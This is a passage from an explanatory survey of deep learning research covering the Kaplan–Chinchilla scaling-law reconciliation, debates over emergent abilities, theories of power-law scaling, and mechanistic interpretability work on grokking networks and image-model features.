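Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the main cause of the disagreement almost without training any models. Embeddings are a negligible share of the weights in a large model, but they make up half the total in a model with around 10 million other weights. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the losses of 20 models across the size range of the 2020 study, then counted weights as that study had, leaving out the embeddings. The best size seemed to grow as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which published constants they used. So a researcher could have arrived at something close to the earlier law from data that followed the Chinchilla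 formula exactly.

They checked this by training five tiny models. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. With so few weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the models consisted largely of embeddings, and these conditions favoured their explanation. The simulation is better evidence because it covered the range that matters. The two groups agree that the way weights were counted mattered most and that decay mattered little. They differ on how much warmup and tuning explain, partly because they started from different versions of the 2020 exponent.

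The Chinchilla paper had a mistake of its own. Its fitted formula implied that Chinchilla should have trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but the other two methods supported roughly 20, which is what the team used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to refit the formula and didn't have the data. The paper did, however, include a chart with a coloured dot for each run. They opened the chart as a vector file, read model size and computation from each dot's position, and converted its colour into a loss, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs, of which they dropped five with very little data and unusually high losses. Their fit was

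L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of about 1.97, hardly different from 1.94. The advice on how to train a model changes much more. At the best size, αA/N^α and βB/D^β should be equal. With the original constants, they are about 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the new constants, both are about 0.028, so Chinchilla was already about the right size. Two formulas that give nearly the same loss for one model can therefore lead to training plans for the next that differ by a factor of three or more.

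The original paper also reported that its exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 runs. After they published, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that they met the fitting program's stopping condition too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added another error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Even with these errors corrected, the refitted formula is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

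### Choices made after seeing the data

The researchers made several of these decisions after looking at their results. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because this produced "significantly cleaner scaling laws", with deep and shallow models falling on one line. They also excluded one-layer networks from some fits because these formed a visible lump in the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a fitting method that gives little weight to outliers, and set its main constant partly by checking how well the formula predicted larger runs. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped their five outliers, then showed that keeping them would not have changed the conclusion.

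These choices were all reasonable, and the researchers disclosed them. But leaving out the embeddings distorted the trend line that developers then used to plan much larger models. A choice that makes a trend look cleaner within the tested range can make extrapolations from it less accurate.

In the 2025 survey *(Mis)Fitting*, Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer examined more than 50 scaling papers. Forty-five described their trends with a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Their own refits showed that changing such details could change the conclusion. Pearce and Song found similar inconsistency in a shorter list of studies. Studies differ in whether they count embeddings and whether they include a floor like E or let the loss fall towards zero. The floor has a large effect on the exponent. In the 2020 study, the loss falls as C^−0.057. With the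 refitted Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla losses, counted weights the older way and removed the floor, they got an exponent of about 0.07.

A formula's close fit to existing runs does little to ensure that it will predict larger models accurately. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the Chinchilla formula, fits both formulas to several collections of runs. On one full collection, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one for 99.8%, but the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting larger models is about three times as large. When the formulas are fitted to only an L-shaped portion of the same runs, its error on the most distant predictions is about six times as large. The ranking also varies, since an adjusted version of the Chinchilla formula, fitted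 to the full collection, predicted best at the longest range.

A hypothesis formed after seeing the data needs to be tested on new data, which for a scaling law means a training run outside the fitted range. Few such runs exist because they are expensive. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their own formulas contradict each other at around a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten, and must fail at or below that size.

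### Learning from models that other people trained

Few universities can afford hundreds of training runs. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided this cost in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by collecting the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. Models from different developers don't fall on one line relating computation to performance, because some developers get better performance from the same amount of computation. But the scores were so redundant that three combined measures of ability captured about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks.

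This gave them a formula in two steps. Within a family of models from one developer, a combined ability S rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation:

S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where θ and ν differ from family to family. A score on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve in those abilities, and this curve is the same for every family. They fitted the curves on weaker models and used them to predict stronger ones, including how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions.

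Like much of epidemiology, this method relies on observation, since nobody assigned these models their sizes or their data. Developers who spend more on computation probably also have better data and more experienced engineers, so the curves can't show what would happen if a particular developer changed only the size. If questions from a popular benchmark had leaked into many training sets, they would also distort the measure of ability. These problems may not matter much for predicting how the next model from a known family will score, but they matter a good deal for explaining why it gets that score.

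### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but performance on the tasks people use them for may not improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and the version with 13 billion weights did much better. The paper lists dozens of such tasks, and it alarmed some readers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

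Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the test accepts only a perfect answer, the score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the model's steady improvement looks sudden on a graph.

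They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used more test questions, they found that the small models also did better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match or a correct multiple-choice answer. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

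This shows that a sudden jump in a score is not evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. One good reply is that harsh scores are often the right ones, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program that almost runs still doesn't run. Another is that some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted task performance against training loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under a score that gives credit for partial confidence.

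Schaeffer and colleagues later identified another obstacle, which affects multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the right answer and to each wrong one. Scaling laws for loss describe only the probability of the right answer. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reported in 2025 that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

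By 2026, the debate had shifted from whether emergence is real to what changes suddenly. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite two findings that complicate both positions. First, a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt improvements in particular skills, which researchers can see only if they separate the loss by type of example. Second, near a threshold, random variation in training can split models into distinct groups that generalise differently. If a team trains only one model per size and one of them happens to fall in the group that generalises better, the graph will show a jump that might have appeared at a different size with another seed. Kaplan and colleagues found little variation between seeds, but they measured the average loss, and individual skills may vary more. Biderman and colleagues note some success in predicting benchmark scores and call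 for similar predictions of properties such as bias and memorisation.

### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to data but had no solid theory to explain any of them. They wrote that without such a theory, it is hard to know when to trust the laws.

Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that also accounts for smooth loss alongside sudden skills. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Rank them by how often they are needed, and suppose that the frequency of skill k follows a power law:

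p_k ∝ k^−(α+1).

Training reduces the average loss, so it favours the most frequently needed skills. Say that a model with N weights has room for n skills, with n proportional to N, and that it learns the n most common ones. Each missing skill adds a fixed amount to the loss whenever the text calls for it. The remaining loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the missing skills:

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α.

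Since n is proportional to N, the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. The network learns each skill all at once, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills and each is needed so rarely. The exponent depends on how often each skill is needed in the text, not on the network. To get an exponent of 0.076, the frequencies must fall as k^−1.076. This is close to the pattern for words, where the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one.

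Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with exactly this structure. Networks trained on it learned the skills one by one, while the average loss followed a power law. For real language models, they grouped tokens by the weight changes that would improve the model's prediction of each one. Some groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The artificial task shows that the mechanism can work, but it is much less certain that ordinary text divides into skills this way.

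The theory also predicts how loss falls with more data. If a model needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, then D tokens are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss should fall as D^−(α/(α+1)). The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the exponent for size. The original Chinchilla constants fit this fairly well. Their size exponent of 0.339 implies a data exponent of 0.253, and the paper's value was 0.285. But those constants came from the fit that stopped early. In the corrected fit, the size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366, with a standard error of about 0.02. The data exponent is then larger than the size exponent, as it also was in the 2020 results. So the simplest version of the theory does not fit the best available estimates well, although a version in which some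 skills take more weights or more examples than others might do better.

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore offered a rival account in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). Superposition means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles and the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so if interference is the main source of error, doubling the width m should halve the loss above the floor. The researchers found this in small artificial networks with strong superposition, across many patterns of feature frequency. In open language models, the loss fell at close to the same rate.

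Pearce and Song show that when a transformer keeps its proportions as it grows, the number of weights outside the embeddings, N, rises as the cube of its width, m. If loss is proportional to 1/m, as this account predicts, it is therefore proportional to N^(−1/3). That exponent, 0.33, is close to both Chinchilla values, 0.34 and 0.35. It is far from the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, but they fitted their law without a floor, so their exponent measures something different.

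The match is encouraging, but a single number can match for many reasons, and other experiments would be better tests. A team could train a series of models on text in which the rare skills are even rarer. The exponent should change if the skills account is right, but stay about the same under strong superposition. The team could also vary width and depth separately. In the 2020 study, a model with 6 layers did slightly worse than one with 48 layers, although it was 2.7 times as wide. If width alone determined the loss, the wider model should have done clearly better. Perhaps the lost depth raised the loss as much as the extra width lowered it, which a planned series of runs could settle. Sudden drops in the loss on single tokens would favour separate skills, while gradual declines would favour interference.

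Both mechanisms might operate, in different parts of a network or at different sizes. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to early laws of physics, such as Kepler's for the planets and Boyle's for gases, which people used long before anyone could derive them. They list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

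## Taking apart one small network: how grokking was explained

A scaling law predicts how far a network's loss will fall, but it doesn't explain how a particular network arrives at its answers. To learn that, researchers have to examine its internal computations. Grokking was a good case to study because the networks involved are tiny and their task is simple arithmetic, which meant researchers could check an explanation against every possible input.

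Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) carried out the best-known dissection in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP, to add two numbers modulo 113. It read inputs of the form "a b =" and predicted the answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered the training questions perfectly, but it took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions) to get nearly all of the others right.

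### Waves in the weights

Tom Lieberum built the simplest version of the experiment and, according to the paper's list of contributions, found a "surprising periodicity" inside the network. On a plot covering every pair of inputs, a neuron's activation rises and falls in regular waves as either number increases. This was odd because this network, like the one in the original grokking experiments, received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols. The word "surprising" suggests that the team was looking for a mechanism but didn't expect this one. Neel Nanda, who had previously worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic on analysing transformers (AXRP, 2023), then worked out what the waves were for.

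The team first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding table. This rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, showing which frequencies are present. Each column of the table is a list of 113 values, one for each number from 0 to 112, and the waves can have 56 different frequencies, from 1 to 56 cycles over the whole list. A table of random values would need all of them, but this one had substantial strength at only six. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, which the team called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

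### The algorithm

For a key frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network does the following:

1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This gives each number a place on a circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using the formulas cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it can calculate from the results of step 2.
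4. It adds up the scores for all the key frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

Step 2 multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention heads can do part of this multiplication, because they multiply the information they copy by attention weights that also depend on the inputs.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with the single frequency k = 1. The sum is 9, which wraps around to 2. Step 1 places 5 at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 then gives

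(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97,

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the place of 2 on the circle. Step 3 gives these scores:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The score is highest at c = 2, where 9 − c is 7 and the angle is exactly one full turn.

Here the best wrong answers score 0.62, well below the right answer. With modulus 113, the places are so close together that the best wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right one. Choosing another frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, any other frequency just puts the same 113 places in a different order. At frequency 14, the best wrong answers are off by 8, since 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full cycle.

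Combining several frequencies singles out the right answer because the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another. At frequency 35, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.99, so its total over the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 1.95 on those two, but it scores −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five key frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

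### Testing the explanation

An algorithm that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses, so the team first checked how well the proposed algorithm described the network. For each of the 12,769 questions, the network scores all 113 possible answers, which makes about 1.4 million scores. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

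The team then altered the network and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the values from their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that the algorithm needs | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Without them, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss from giving every answer the same probability. Removing everything the algorithm doesn't use lowered the loss, so the removed parts were probably noise.

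The team had chosen the frequencies by looking at the same network they tested, which weakens the evidence, so they repeated the analysis on four more networks trained from different random seeds. Each used three or four frequencies, in different combinations, and removing those frequencies again made performance worse than chance. The team also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. Every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm.

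### How sudden was the jump?

Nanda and colleagues then looked for signs of the algorithm earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which can change steadily while the usual accuracy curve is flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, so it measures how well the algorithm would perform by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with the key frequencies removed. Memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the algorithm.

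For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Its training loss and excluded loss fell together, and restricted loss stayed high. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The team called this phase circuit formation, because the network was building the algorithm. In the cleanup phase, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers. The test loss dropped suddenly during cleanup, after the algorithm was in place.

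Before its accuracy jumped, the network had spent about 8,000 epochs gradually building the mechanism behind the jump. Some researchers had suggested that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training questions until it finds one that generalises, but in that case there should have been no steady progress beforehand.

The measures can only be calculated after a run has finished, because the key frequencies differ from seed to seed. The team mentions a version that tries all 56 frequencies, but they had no way to predict when a jump would come. The measures also don't carry over directly to other arithmetic operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies the network uses works well for modular addition. For multiplication, a better measure was how strongly the weights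 favour sines over cosines, or the reverse.

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked the phases with another method, which splits each of a network's predictions into contributions from individual weights, training examples and training steps. On a modular addition transformer, the results supported the earlier phases but changed the description of the last one, cleanup. In the paper's account, the network's first and last layers align during cleanup around a computation the network learned after memorising, which would mean that the network is still partly building its solution in that phase.

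### The clock and the pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave both inputs equal attention. Both usually placed the numbers on circles, but only the first behaved as Nanda and colleagues' algorithm predicts. Zhong and colleagues called that algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

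The pizza algorithm is easiest to picture on a clock face, with addition modulo 12. It finds the midpoint of the straight line between two hours, instead of adding their angles. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 2. For 12 and 4, it lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and for 8 and 8 it is at 8, directly opposite 2. All these pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each answer has its own line, so the answer can be read from the line on which the midpoint lies. The method fails for opposite hours, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

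The two algorithms give the possible answers different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are. Zhong and colleagues tested for this with a measure they called distance irrelevance, which is the average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the equal-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

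The researchers also mixed equal and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, with wider networks switching at a larger share. This is probably because the clock needs multiplication, which attention provides, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily produce.

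Most of the networks did not fit either description neatly. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict standard for placing numbers on circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not explain in detail.

Researchers can tell which of the two algorithms a network uses by measuring distance irrelevance. A good fit to cosine waves is not enough, because when *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial pizza scores, the clock's waves still accounted for 81% of their variation. The networks trained for that study, using several learning rules, all scored at least 0.976 for distance irrelevance, so they were clearly closer to clocks.

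*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two algorithms are really one and describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, this theorem lets you identify a number below 35 from its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 17. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also re-examines the distinction, comparing both kinds of attention with two networks that have no attention. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves.

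No test has settled whether clocks and pizzas are one algorithm or two, and it is hard to see how a test could, because the answer depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Both combine several unreliable frequencies into a reliable answer, which is what the common description covers. But Zhong and colleagues' measurements show that networks do differ in how they process each frequency.

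### A disagreement about permutations

The dispute over permutations was more serious, because two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and reported different mechanisms. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. The network reads two permutations, a and b, and predicts ab, the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs, leaving 8,640 for testing.

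Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that extends the clock. It gives each permutation a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Mathematicians call such a system a representation. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the clock formula multiplied by two.

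In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the other 15% did not change the loss. Other networks also used this algorithm, but which representations they learned, and in what order, varied between seeds. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share general principles but do not all form the same circuits. Dissecting one network is therefore not enough to learn what another will do.

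Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reached "completely different conclusions". They began by looking through the weights and activations, and saw in a chart of one neuron that the contribution from the left-hand permutation took only a few values. They found the same in almost every other neuron, and worked out that each value corresponded to a set of permutations called a coset.

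One kind of neuron helps determine whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. This happens when the first permutation moves object 1 to the same place from which the second moves an object to place 5. Each permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's total, depending on its place, and the signs are arranged so that the two contributions cancel when the places match. The neuron outputs zero when the total is zero or negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed responds to negative totals. The network can identify the whole combined permutation with 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and place.

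Both teams had experimental support for their accounts, which is possible because the accounts overlap mathematically. A function that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a combination of a constant and entries of one of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' main network. The other representation records whether a permutation requires an odd or an even number of swaps, and Stander and colleagues found neurons for that too. An ablation that keeps only those two representations would therefore preserve both mechanisms, so it can't show which one the neurons implement.

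*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that both accounts had left much of the networks' structure unexplained. It proposed an account that combined them and tested it with compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had developed on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. A compact proof guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation of the network allows a shorter proof, because it shows which calculations can be skipped. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof can guarantee only a low accuracy.

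The combined account passed this test for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed turned out to work in some other way. This is the closest thing to a decisive test in the dispute, and it showed that both original accounts were incomplete. But the method is hard to extend to larger models, because a proof has to assume the worst case for every small error in the explanation, and those errors add up.

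Stander and colleagues wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to do this work and be confident in the conclusions. The representation account might still look settled if the second team had not repeated the first team's experiment.

### A theory that predicted something new

These analyses show what a network has learned, but they don't fully explain why it first memorises the training examples and then switches to a general rule. Nanda and colleagues speculated in an appendix that memorising requires a more complex solution with each additional example, while the complexity of a general rule stays the same, so beyond some amount of data the general rule should be simpler.

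Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this after-the-fact hypothesis into a theory that they could test on new runs. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. After the network has memorised its training data, it can still reduce the prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. That normally requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights.

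"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking requires two circuits, one that generalises and one that only memorises, and that the general circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. A minimal simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables also grokked. The test loss never fell when the general table was made less efficient, and it fell at once when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

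The theory implies a critical amount of training data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. To test whether memorising gets less efficient with more data, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that had learned the general rule did not.

They then derived a more surprising prediction from the theory. If a network has already grokked and training continues on fewer examples than the critical amount, it should go back to memorising, which they called ungrokking. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new task, because the researchers only removed examples. They also predicted that the critical amount should not depend on the strength of weight decay, since the penalty affects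 both circuits. In the experiments, test accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero once the reduced dataset was small enough, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

They also expected that close to the critical amount of training data, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only middling test accuracy, an effect they called semi-grokking. To look for it, they trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six networks clearly showed the effect, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support than the ungrokking results, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking without requiring it and the researchers had searched where it was most likely to appear.

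The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Power and colleagues had seen grokking without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' addition networks needed it or some other restraint to grok. Varma and colleagues suggest that training without weight decay also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly. They do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn.

In 2023 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation for this delay. They argued that a network can begin in a "lazy" state, in which it fits the training data by combining the features it started with, while hardly changing them. It learns features suited to the task only later, when it enters a "rich" state. If the original features are poorly suited to the task but good enough to fit the training examples, the network fits those examples early and generalises late. They produced grokking this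 way in a small network without weight decay, and could change the delay by rescaling the network's output.

Both theories may well be right. The lazy-to-rich account offers a reason for the slow learning that Varma and colleagues had to assume, and it covers cases without weight decay. But by itself it has more trouble explaining ungrokking, in which a network that already has good features stops using them after some of its training data is removed. Circuit efficiency predicted that result, including the point about weight decay, so it is the better-tested theory for the cases it covers.

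### Does grokking happen in large language models?

Language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas grokking networks train on the same examples thousands of times. This makes grokking hard even to define for a language model. Nanda and colleagues had already found that limited data matters for grokking. A network they trained to add five-digit numbers grokked when it had only 700 examples, but its training and test loss fell together when they kept supplying fresh ones.

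*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposed tracking the change from memorisation to generalisation without a test set. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) made a substitute for a test set from pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained the difference and the words needed to judge it. They counted the pair as a training example if the phrase occurred in a given stretch of the training text, and as a test example if it did not. For all five kinds of grammar they studied, the model generalised only after a delay. The attention linking the crucial word to its context was concentrated in a few heads.

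This resembles grokking, but it may have a simpler explanation. Phrases missing from a stretch of text are probably rarer and may contain rarer words, so a model could take longer to handle them even if it never switched from memorising to using a rule. Ruling this out would require comparing phrases of similar rarity.

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments transfer to large-scale language model training, but they cite two similar patterns outside the usual grokking experiments. In one study, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before a model improved on a grammar test. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving, and its performance then rose quickly. Similarly, the addition network was building its algorithm between epochs 1,400 and 9,400,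 when its test loss had barely moved.

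## Looking inside large trained models

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of the addition network against every possible input. A large language model has billions of weights and too many possible inputs to list, so researchers usually survey its units, attention heads or directions for anything recognisable, then study what they find in more detail.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this kind of work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A survey of a network's parts mostly covers the first two. It can show, for example, that the network contains a unit that responds to curves. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that unit, and examine other networks to find out whether they have one too.

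### What makes a unit respond

The simplest method is to run many images or texts through the network and look at the ones that activate a given unit most strongly. Barez and colleagues write that researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of text networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

The inputs that most activate a unit usually have several things in common, and the unit may respond to only one of them. Sharkey and colleagues note that some image classifiers identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A unit that detected those fingers would have photographs of fish as its top images, so a researcher could mistake it for a fish detector.

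Synthesising an input can help to separate the two. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image x to maximise

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the search for adversarial examples, which also holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The photographs that most excited one unit showed baseballs, but the synthetic image showed stripes, so the unit was probably responding to the stitching. Without the penalty the result tends to look like noise. A readable picture therefore owes something to the researchers' choice of R.

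In 2020 Olah and colleagues used both methods, and several others, on an image classifier called InceptionV1. Their article *Zoom In* describes a family of units in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit preferring a different orientation. Many researchers doubted that single units could have such tidy meanings, so the team collected seven kinds of evidence:

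- The synthetic images came out as curves.
- The photographs that most excited each unit contained curves at the expected angle.
- The units responded to artificial curves that the team drew, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the team rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation took over.
- The weights leading into each unit spelled out a sensible method, combining earlier detectors for short lines at the angles found along the curve.
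- Later units that drew on the curve detectors responded to shapes such as circles and spirals.
- The team set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account, and it behaved much like the trained one.

The last test is the most convincing, because it would have failed if the team had misread the weights. The evidence from later units also helps show how the network uses the detectors, which can't be learned from the images that activate them most strongly. Olah and colleagues found similar detectors in three other image networks, but they had compared only a few features this way and called the idea that different networks learn the same features speculative.

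In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. The researchers compared such neurons to one that neuroscientists had recorded in a human brain in 2005, which responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

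For a neuron that seemed to represent Donald Trump, the team labelled images from across its full range of activation. Images of Trump activated it most strongly, and images of people around him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. Looking only at the top images would have made the neuron seem more specific to Trump than it was.

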